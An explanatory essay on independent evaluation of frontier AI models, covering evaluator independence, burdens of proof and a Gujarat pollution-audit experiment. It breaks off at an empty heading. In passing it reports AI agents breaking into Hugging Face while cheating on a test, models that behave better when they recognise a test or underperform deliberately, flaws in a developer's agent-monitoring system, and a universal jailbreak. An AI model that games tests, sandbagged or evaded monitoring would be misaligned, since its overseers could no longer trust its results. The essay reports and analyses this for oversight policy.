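# Third-party evaluation of AI systems: independence, access, time, and when poor conditions should shift the burden of proof

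## What is third-party evaluation of AI, and what is a burden of proof?

Third-party evaluation of artificial intelligence is the testing of an AI model, or the review of its developer's safety claims, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor one of its customers. The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Developers also test their own models, which they know far better than an outsider does, but they have a product to launch. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a release date. They add that a close-knit team tends to censor its own doubts, which an outsider has less reason to do.

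A burden of proof is a rule for deciding a question that the evidence may not settle. It determines who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, but it applies wherever someone must decide without knowing enough. People making decisions about an AI model are often in that position, especially if the outside evaluator had only a few days, saw little of the system, or could not risk offending the company under review.

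### Who evaluates, and what they examine

The developer's own staff do the first round of evaluation. Sometimes they bring in contractors for expertise or extra hands, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls "supplementation". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that, for two of the company's 2025 releases, a panel of outside experts ran their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing. They scored how much it would help a novice and how much it would help an expert. OpenAI used these scores as one input to its assessment, not as a separate verdict.

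Outside non-profits and firms do reach their own conclusions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies how far models can act without supervision, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the head of another non-profit in the field estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Being paid does not clearly distinguish contractors from these organisations, since OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and some decline.

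Some governments have their own testers, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most evaluations. They also distrust a purely private system, and favor private auditors working under public supervision.

The word "evaluation" covers several kinds of test. The oldest kind measures capabilities, meaning what a model can do if somebody tries hard to make it. METR began by testing whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and copy itself across the internet. According to Time, its researchers gave the model every advantage they could, with the best prompts they could find, useful tools and extra training on the necessary skills. Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. The reasoning is that a model that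 fails badly with all that help will also fail without it, though METR's founder, Beth Barnes, expected this inference to become less reliable as models improved. Tests have become more demanding as models have become more capable. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated a model like a chatbot. AISI now gives models a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

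In other tests, testers try to get round safeguards, the measures that keep users away from a dangerous capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. A third kind of test examines a model's tendencies, meaning whether it lies or does things nobody assigned to it. Tendencies are hard to test because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. An OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. For GPT-5, OpenAI let several outside groups read the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, because deliberate underperformance might show up only there.

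An evaluator can also review the developer's methods instead of testing the model. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone may download and modify, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. Few outsiders have the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its procedure instead. Over several weeks, it shared test runs and details of the training with them. It changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and gave reasons for rejecting others. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing a method will not reveal mistakes in carrying it out.

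Evaluators can also review a developer's written risk report, rather than the model itself. The report argues from the developer's evidence to a conclusion about safety, and the reviewer checks each step for unstated assumptions or for places where the developer has treated not finding a problem as evidence that none exists. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage in this way, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has since proposed that every leading developer engage at least one independent evaluator to publish such a review.

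Finally, evaluators investigate incidents. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for such inquiries involves reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

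Brundage and colleagues define these terms more strictly. They use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation behind it, "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "audit" for a systematic examination that gives other people grounds for confidence. Calling all three "evaluation" is fine when discussing working conditions, because someone reviewing documents can depend on the developer, see too little or run out of time, just as a tester can.

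### What a result is for

A developer can use an evaluation's results to learn what to fix. The public can use them to learn what the developer has built and how well the company controls it. The results can also be used to decide whether the developer may train a model further or release it. People confuse these uses, partly because one evaluation often serves more than one of them.

The first is the best established. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by AISI and CAISI that found problems which developers then repaired before release. The second requires more, because the public has to be able to see the finding and judge how the evaluator reached it. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public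 a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The report gave OpenAI what it needed to patch the vulnerabilities, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards. The two evaluators had not verified these fixes.

In the third use, the developer normally makes the decision itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called instead for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compares this to aircraft inspection.

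Conditions that are good enough for the first use can be far too poor for the third, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with harmful requests of all kinds. OpenAI says it addressed the problem and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But AISI could not properly test that final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

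AISI's conditions were good enough for telling OpenAI what to fix. Even a rushed test can find real flaws in the safeguards, and OpenAI could start work on them the same day. But the decision to release the model depends on whether any serious flaw remains in the version customers will get, and six hours spent breaking an earlier version cannot answer that. None of this means GPT-5.5 is dangerous, as the Transformer article notes. OpenAI also monitors use and bans suspicious accounts, and the repaired safeguards may well hold, but nobody independent of OpenAI's own arrangements had checked them.

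Not every evaluation needs the conditions required for a release decision. Brundage and colleagues warn that a single standard for all purposes would either weaken the most important audits or make the others needlessly burdensome. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that would bear the cost, thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model that is far from a dangerous threshold. That seems right, as long as someone has good grounds for believing the model is far from it.

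### From the first outside tests to embedded evaluators

The practice is only a few years old. Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing these tests, and founded ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023. OpenAI dates its support for outside testing of unreleased models to GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. That July, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had submitted its models to independent evaluators. In November, governments at a summit in Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration, which gave developers of the most powerful systems a responsibility to test them for safety. By 2025, OpenAI was giving early versions of o3 to government institutes and three private evaluators, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Reviews of methods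 and risk reports began around the same time. On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slower AI development and proposed embedded evaluation, in which outside staff work inside the developer and use some of its internal systems. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reported that Anthropic immediately committed to permanent evaluators with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted Amodei as saying they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same, but many safety researchers thought the programme it announced in November was much narrower than his promise, according to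 Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Suppose a woman leaves a coat with a dry cleaner and gets it back with a scorch mark. She sues the cleaner for the damage, saying he was careless.

She starts with the burden of production, the duty to put forward evidence on a question. If she brings neither the coat nor the ticket, the judge can dismiss the claim without hearing from the cleaner. If she brings both and gives her account, she has probably given the judge enough evidence to consider.

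Suppose both sides have now spoken, and the judge finds their stories equally likely. The judge must still rule for one of them, so the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion, which is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Here that is ordinarily the customer, because she is asking the court to act.

The standard of proof is separate from the burden and sets how convinced the judge must be. Most civil disputes require only "more likely than not", while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard also affects how much the burden of persuasion matters. Under "more likely than not", the burden decides the case only when the judge finds both sides equally likely to be right. It would matter much more if a court required 95% certainty. If the customer had to prove carelessness, she would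 lose whenever the judge thought it less than 95% likely. If the cleaner had to prove that he took care, he would lose whenever the judge thought carelessness more than 5% likely. So whenever the judge put the likelihood of carelessness between 5% and 95%, whoever bore the burden would lose.

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the decision-maker must draw once a specified fact is established, unless the other side disproves that conclusion. Many courts apply one to goods that people leave in someone else's care. If a customer proves that she gave a dry cleaner an undamaged coat and got it back scorched, the judge must conclude that the cleaner was careless unless he proves otherwise, for example by showing that the maker's label gave the wrong temperature. The usual justification is that the cleaner knows how the coat was handled and the customer has no way of finding out.

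Presumptions differ in how much they require of the cleaner. In US federal civil cases, Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence provides that, by default, a presumption shifts only the burden of production. The cleaner must produce evidence, but the customer still has to persuade the judge. When goods are left in someone's care, English courts go further and require the keeper to persuade the judge that he was not at fault. "The burden shifts" can therefore mean two different things, and people who argue about AI do not always specify which they want.

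### Who must now prove what?

Like the cleaner, an AI developer has evidence that outsiders lack. It holds the training records and the unreleased versions of the model, employs the people who know where the problems are, and decides what outsiders can see. But while the customer can show the judge a scorched coat, before a release there is usually no damage to show, only an inspection carried out under bad conditions. This is a structural defect, meaning a fault in the conditions under which people worked rather than a mistake in the work itself. Criminal courts have faced this problem when a defendant's lawyer had no real chance to do the job. They have had to decide when the defendant must show that the failure harmed the defence, and when to presume that it did.

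With GPT-5.5, the burden could stay on the critics, so that anyone who thought the release unsafe would have to produce a working jailbreak of the final version. A rule could instead shift the burden of production to OpenAI by requiring it to hand over the records of its own final tests. A stricter rule would require OpenAI to convince someone that the safeguards held, and to withhold the model if the evidence was evenly balanced. Or AISI's inability to test the final version could create a presumption that the safeguards were inadequate, which OpenAI would have to disprove.

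All but the first of these rules need a decision-maker other than the developer, and the Transformer piece complained that OpenAI had no obligation to heed the evaluators. If such a decision-maker received an evaluation that was too dependent on the developer, too shallow or too short, it would have to decide whether a critic must still show that the model is dangerous or the developer must now show that it is safe, and to what standard.

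## What makes an evaluator independent?

An evaluator is independent of a developer if it has nothing to gain or lose from its findings. By that definition, probably nobody in the field is fully independent. METR comes closer than most because it is funded mainly by donations and refuses money from AI companies and their employees. But the companies give it free use of their models. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that this free access and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

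A conflict of interest can affect an evaluator's judgement calls, though it seldom makes anyone lie. Evaluators have to decide which tests to run, how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something, and whether a strange transcript is a warning or a glitch. An honest person who would rather not upset the developer can lean slightly in the developer's favour on each decision. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to work out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible readings, which left plenty of room for this kind of bias. Outsiders can't easily tell bias from judgement in such a case, so they look at the evaluator's ties to the developer.

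### How a tie can bend a finding

A developer that owns an evaluator or picks its board can replace the director or cut a project's funding without ever commenting on a report, and the staff know this. If a rival developer owns the evaluator, the pressure is toward harsher reports, because the rival gains from them. A small shareholder has no such power, but a young evaluator that expects to raise money again will consider how its investors would react to a particular result.

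An evaluator's other business with the developer can threaten its independence more than the fee for the evaluation. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, many critics blamed the consulting fees for the auditors' leniency. In a firm like that, colleagues with sales targets can pressure evaluators even if the developer doesn't. If the firm also sells the developer's product to its own clients, an unfavorable report costs it sales.

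Staff members' ties to a developer can bias an evaluation in different directions. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer loses money if a bad report lowers the company's value. One who hopes to work there wants to impress people who may be colleagues of those under review. The effect of past employment is less predictable, because a former employee may go easy on old friends or on methods he helped build, or he may have left in anger and be too harsh. A spouse's salary or a sister's shares can also give an evaluator a stake in the company. METR disclosed in one report that it worked out of a research centre that also housed some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with staff at such companies.

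A developer can also distort a result by controlling the method or the conclusions, even if the evaluator has no motive to please it. If the developer allows tests for biological knowledge but not for hacking, the report will contain nothing about hacking, however scrupulous the evaluator is. The developer can also insist on approving the report's text. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists "methodological independence" among the benefits of outside assessment. This is narrower than freedom from ties to the developer, because an evaluator that designs its own tests has methodological independence even if the developer is its biggest customer.

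Finally, the evaluator may want to be invited back. No law obliges a developer to let evaluators in, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Without access, an evaluator has much less reason to exist. The wish to keep access can therefore influence even an evaluator with no shares, contracts or friends at the company, without any threat from the developer. METR's *Updates* page lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

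Some evidence suggests that a developer will tolerate criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's case about the risks of automated research was inadequately supported, and that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic still gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks from mid-August, access that METR called "unprecedented", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But this example involves only one developer and one well-known evaluator. The public might never hear about it if a developer stopped inviting a less prominent evaluator.

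### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators who adopt it complete a checklist for each piece of work. Early adopters include METR and SecureBio. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reviewed AEF-1's clauses on independence and judged most of them inadequate.

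Clause 2.2 says the "system provider", here the developer under evaluation, must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any relevant conflicts of interest. Among the more specific items that follow, item 3 calls for disclosure of equity stakes, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Item 5 asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

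SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it complies. SecureBio discloses whether it received funding for an assessment and never takes money that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal, but they may not redact unfavourable findings.

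So AEF-1 prohibits developers from controlling an evaluator, but requires only disclosure for most other ties. Removing a conflict is more effective than disclosing it, because disclosure leaves the motive in place and readers can't tell how much to discount the finding. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the company to keeping anyone with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. The company also refuses investments and miscellaneous grants from organisations it evaluates, though it does charge them for the work. METR takes an intermediate approach, mitigating conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest.

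### The objections to AEF-1

Bak-Coleman first objects to the word "simultaneously". An evaluator who left the developer last month, finished consulting for it last week, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. He points out that medical and scientific journals also ask about the recent past. *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission, and he cites *JAMA* as having a similar rule.

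Bak-Coleman gives two examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR, and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not show his recent employment at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the company's published account of its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a report for Transluce, a non-profit research lab, that evaluated the same model's mental-health behaviour. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that either man's past work for OpenAI changed a finding, but readers would want to know about it, and AEF-1's question about employment did not require anyone to disclose it.

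A second gap is that the clause on control covers only the developer under evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic could each control an evaluator that assesses the other without breaching the clause. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Under those rules, a panellist's tie to a company counts if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion.

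Bak-Coleman also thinks the standard is too lenient on family and donors, who can have stakes in AI companies that nobody has to disclose. In his example, which uses the Raggedy Ann dolls as characters, Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. Their father has also invested in the company. While Andy is evaluating it, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, and he worries that a negative report would lose him both the job and future evaluations. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

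The general part of clause 2.4 covers all relevant conflicts, and Andy could hardly read it honestly and keep quiet about the job. But the checklist has no specific question that would force a less honest Andy to lie to hide it. That's a real weakness, since people fill in forms by answering the questions in front of them, but the Forum could easily fix it by asking about the past four years, current job talks, and relatives and major donors.

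The remaining objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with the leverage that future access gives developers over evaluators. This is much harder to fix with a form, because nearly every evaluator would have to tick the box saying that it hopes to be invited back, and readers would learn nothing. The tie will remain as long as developers choose their evaluators, even if evaluators disclose it.

The medical comparison supports Bak-Coleman on disclosure more than it supports banning people with ties. Under a rule like that of *PNAS*, readers learn about an author's interests and the author can still publish. The cardiology rule is stricter. A panellist with a relevant tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Evaluators could adopt a similar rule, under which Cunningham could explain to his METR colleagues how OpenAI works but leave them to judge what the evidence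 shows about the company.

### The letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter terms in some respects. It appeared on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories want companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", keep full editorial control, and both disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. At a minimum, no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings. The signatories separately ask for protection against retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

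Because the first condition refers to frontier AI companies in general, it also covers ownership by a rival, which closes the gap in clause 2.2 of AEF-1. The signatories also want other significant business removed, not just disclosed. They don't say how large a shareholding counts as ownership or how much business is significant. Job offers, past employment and family ties fall only under the general duty to disclose and mitigate. The signatories describe the list as incomplete.

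On 28 November, five days before his post on AEF-1, Bak-Coleman published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), which asks whether the Forum's own members could pass the test of meaningful independence. It maps their funders and staff. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluation organisations, and people move between all three. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and then for one of the philanthropic funders. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel about the same arrangement between oil companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

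He expects the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. This doesn't satisfy him, because he cares about the structure and how it looks from outside, whatever the individuals intend. He quotes METR's own policy, which requires staff to ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust an assessment materially less if they knew every detail of the conflicts of interest. He says some people involved with the Forum contacted him after this post and pointed him to AEF-1, which led to his second post.

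The map is good evidence that a small circle of people and donors supports much of this work, but weak evidence that any finding is wrong. A donor with Anthropic shares has a reason to protect Anthropic, but is separated from the person deciding whether a transcript is worrying by a charity, a grant and a director. The donor's interest might still have some influence. Bak-Coleman links to a Cochrane review of drug and device research, which found that studies paid for by the manufacturer favoured its product more often than other studies did. Nobody could have detected that pattern by reading one study. But those manufacturers paid for the studies directly, so their tie to the research was much closer than the donor's tie to the evaluation.

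The map may be a bigger problem for another of the letter's conditions, that each company embed several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. Having several evaluators is a good safeguard if their biases differ. But if they share funders, former colleagues and a view of what matters, they may all make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another's findings.

### Independence and competence

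The best defence of these ties is that they come with expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators must have people who know the subject, which will probably mean "their careers have crossed" with those of the people they assess. Someone who has never worked near a frontier model may not know where a developer's problems usually are, or notice when something is missing from a reassuring chart.

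Competence is a separate requirement from independence. A workshop report from the EU's AI Office, which appears on the European Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers both evaluators' qualifications and their independence. An evaluator with no ties to the developer but little skill can easily miss a danger and issue a clean report, meaning a report of no danger above the level the evaluator was looking for. A skilled evaluator who badly wants the developer's next contract can issue the same report, and a reader could not tell which had happened.

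The two requirements conflict only when someone proposes to exclude people. METR said its conflict policy balances "required skills and potential bias", and a small field would lose too many skilled people if it excluded everyone who once worked at OpenAI. Asking those people to list their jobs from the past four years excludes no one. Bloomfield's point is therefore a good argument against banning former employees, but it doesn't answer Bak-Coleman's complaint about disclosure. It also does little to justify business ties, since evaluators learn how models fail by working on them and don't need a sales partnership with the developer to do that.

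### Faculty, Goodfire and the job talks

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced an evaluation partnership with Accenture, the consulting firm that owns the AI company Faculty. NPR called it the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in large companies. It therefore has a commercial interest in the reputation of those tools while its evaluators examine whether Anthropic is safe.

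Having the evaluators work only for Faculty and never meet the people selling Anthropic's products might help, but it would not remove the conflict, because a parent company can usually decide a subsidiary's budget and who runs it. The arrangement fails the letter's condition on other significant business if the parent's business counts, as it seems it should. It would breach clause 2.2 of AEF-1 only if the partnership were large enough to give Anthropic financial control, but clause 2.4 would require disclosure either way. When NPR asked about the conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention it, and Anthropic did not reply.

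In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, a harsh report on OpenAI would help one of Goodfire's shareholders, while a lenient one might help Goodfire keep OpenAI's business. There is no reason to assume these motives cancel out.

AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The letter's objection would presumably apply if Anthropic owned or governed Goodfire, but most people wouldn't call an investor in one funding round an owner. The cardiologists' rule fits better here because it covers ties to competitors whether or not they involve control. It would let Goodfire contribute its technical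 work on OpenAI's models but leave the verdict to an assessor that no OpenAI competitor has invested in.

The third case comes from METR's October review of Anthropic, which appeared shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment, which was correct as the question was worded. Bak-Coleman treats this as an example of the loophole being used, but his source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures. To its credit, METR told readers more than the question required. Disclosing the conflict did not remove it, however, and how much it mattered depends on what the evaluator did in the review and who at Anthropic knew about the talks.

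Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Some of those conclusions were awkward for the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out of the same work, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

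An unwelcome finding is normally a fairly good sign that the evaluator felt free to report it. That inference is weaker here because METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which might alarm a regulator but could please a prospective investor. It is unclear which answer an evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic would have wanted to give. If METR had kept that evaluator away from the conclusions, readers would not have needed to guess.

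## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Disclosure rules and bans on shareholdings still let the developer choose its evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which worries experts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Sometimes the developer also pays. When Anthropic announced its work with Faculty, it said it would fund Accenture's part directly "given the importance and urgency of this work", CNBC (2026) reported. Anthropic added that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

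### How choosing the evaluator rewards leniency

Suppose a developer can hire any of five evaluators. All are honest and competent, but some are quicker to treat a strange transcript as a warning. The developer hires one of the stricter ones, gets an awkward report, and hires another evaluator for its next model. If the next report is mild, the developer has no reason to change again. After a few releases, the lenient evaluators have most of the work, though nobody has lied or asked anyone else to. The strict ones can guess why they lost the contract, and they must either become more lenient or find other income. A reputation for mildness also attracts other developers, none of whom has to explain why it changed evaluators.

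Payment makes this worse, because an evaluator that gets half its income from one developer has to consider, when it drafts its conclusions, whether it could still pay its staff if it lost that client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Price competition also discourages careful testing, which costs the evaluator money and wins it no business if the customer mainly wants a clean report.

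### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test what happens when factories no longer control the hiring of their auditors. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's wastewater and chimney emissions, and files a report with the regulator. The state's High Court set up this system because government inspections seemed to be failing.

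Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the rules were strict. The regulator certified every audit team and reviewed the certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

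The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. Each plant in the reformed system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, nearly twice the 24,000 that plants under the old system reported paying on average. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

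Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors of these plants had no warning that their readings might be checked. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of the plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

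Under the reform, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the reform had not simply attracted more honest auditors. It didn't end false reporting, since suspiciously many particle readings still came in just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the reformed audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, mainly in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference.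 When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

The researchers changed everything together, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. They suggest the parts might need one another, because higher pay alone would leave room for bribes, re-checks alone would leave auditors wanting to be rehired, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus and the re-checks. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else might have changed at the same time.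 The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. Auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system, but no more accurately at the reformed plants. They may have realised that re-checks could happen under the old system too.

### What AI evaluation could copy

Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer looks feasible, even though there are few evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that the field of frontier AI evaluation has only a few hundred full-time staff, concentrated in a handful of organisations. But even a random draw between two or three qualified evaluators would stop a developer from dropping one after a bad report. The developer would need a right to object, for example if a rival owned part of the evaluator, and someone else would have to rule on the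 objection.

A fixed fee is also easy to copy, but it has to cover the work. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that a realistic test of hacking ability would require buying information about unpublished software flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 would cost one to two million dollars. A developer had suggested that its model could look for flaws on the open internet instead. An evaluator on a low fee might have to accept that cheaper test, much as Gujarat's auditors skipped measurements.

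Re-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same equipment. A second AI evaluation team could repeat some of the first team's capability tests on the same version of the model. If the second team got the model to do something the first had reported it couldn't do, the first report was wrong, whether from leniency or lack of skill. If the second team failed too, that would show much less, because both teams might have missed the capability. An accuracy bonus could work for these tests, but it would be a bad idea for reviews of a developer's risk report, where careful people can read the same evidence differently. Reviewers paid for agreeing with a second reviewer would start guessing what that reviewer would write.

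The drop in pollution probably depended on the regulator's power to close factories. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. AI largely lacks a regulator with this kind of power, so a developer that normally makes its own release decisions could receive a more truthful report and release the same model anyway.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. Frontier AI has far too few developers to repeat the experiment with half of them as a comparison group. Researchers could randomise by model release instead, assigning the evaluator for some releases, letting the developer choose for others, and having a second team re-test a sample of both.

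### When the developer pays

Developers have more money for evaluation than anyone else, and they can start paying immediately. For-profit evaluators can also attract investors. Vals AI, which measures how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, CNBC reported. Developer-paid evaluation could therefore probably grow fastest. It also gives the developer the most power over the result, because the same company assigns the work, pays for it and decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

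Credit ratings rest more on judgement than smoke samples do, so they are a closer parallel to AI evaluation. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, but its result is what one would expect if repeat business was influencing judgement.

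Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom wants the government to license evaluators. Licensing might keep out incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors had government certificates too, and a developer can still pick the most lenient licensed evaluator.

### When donors pay

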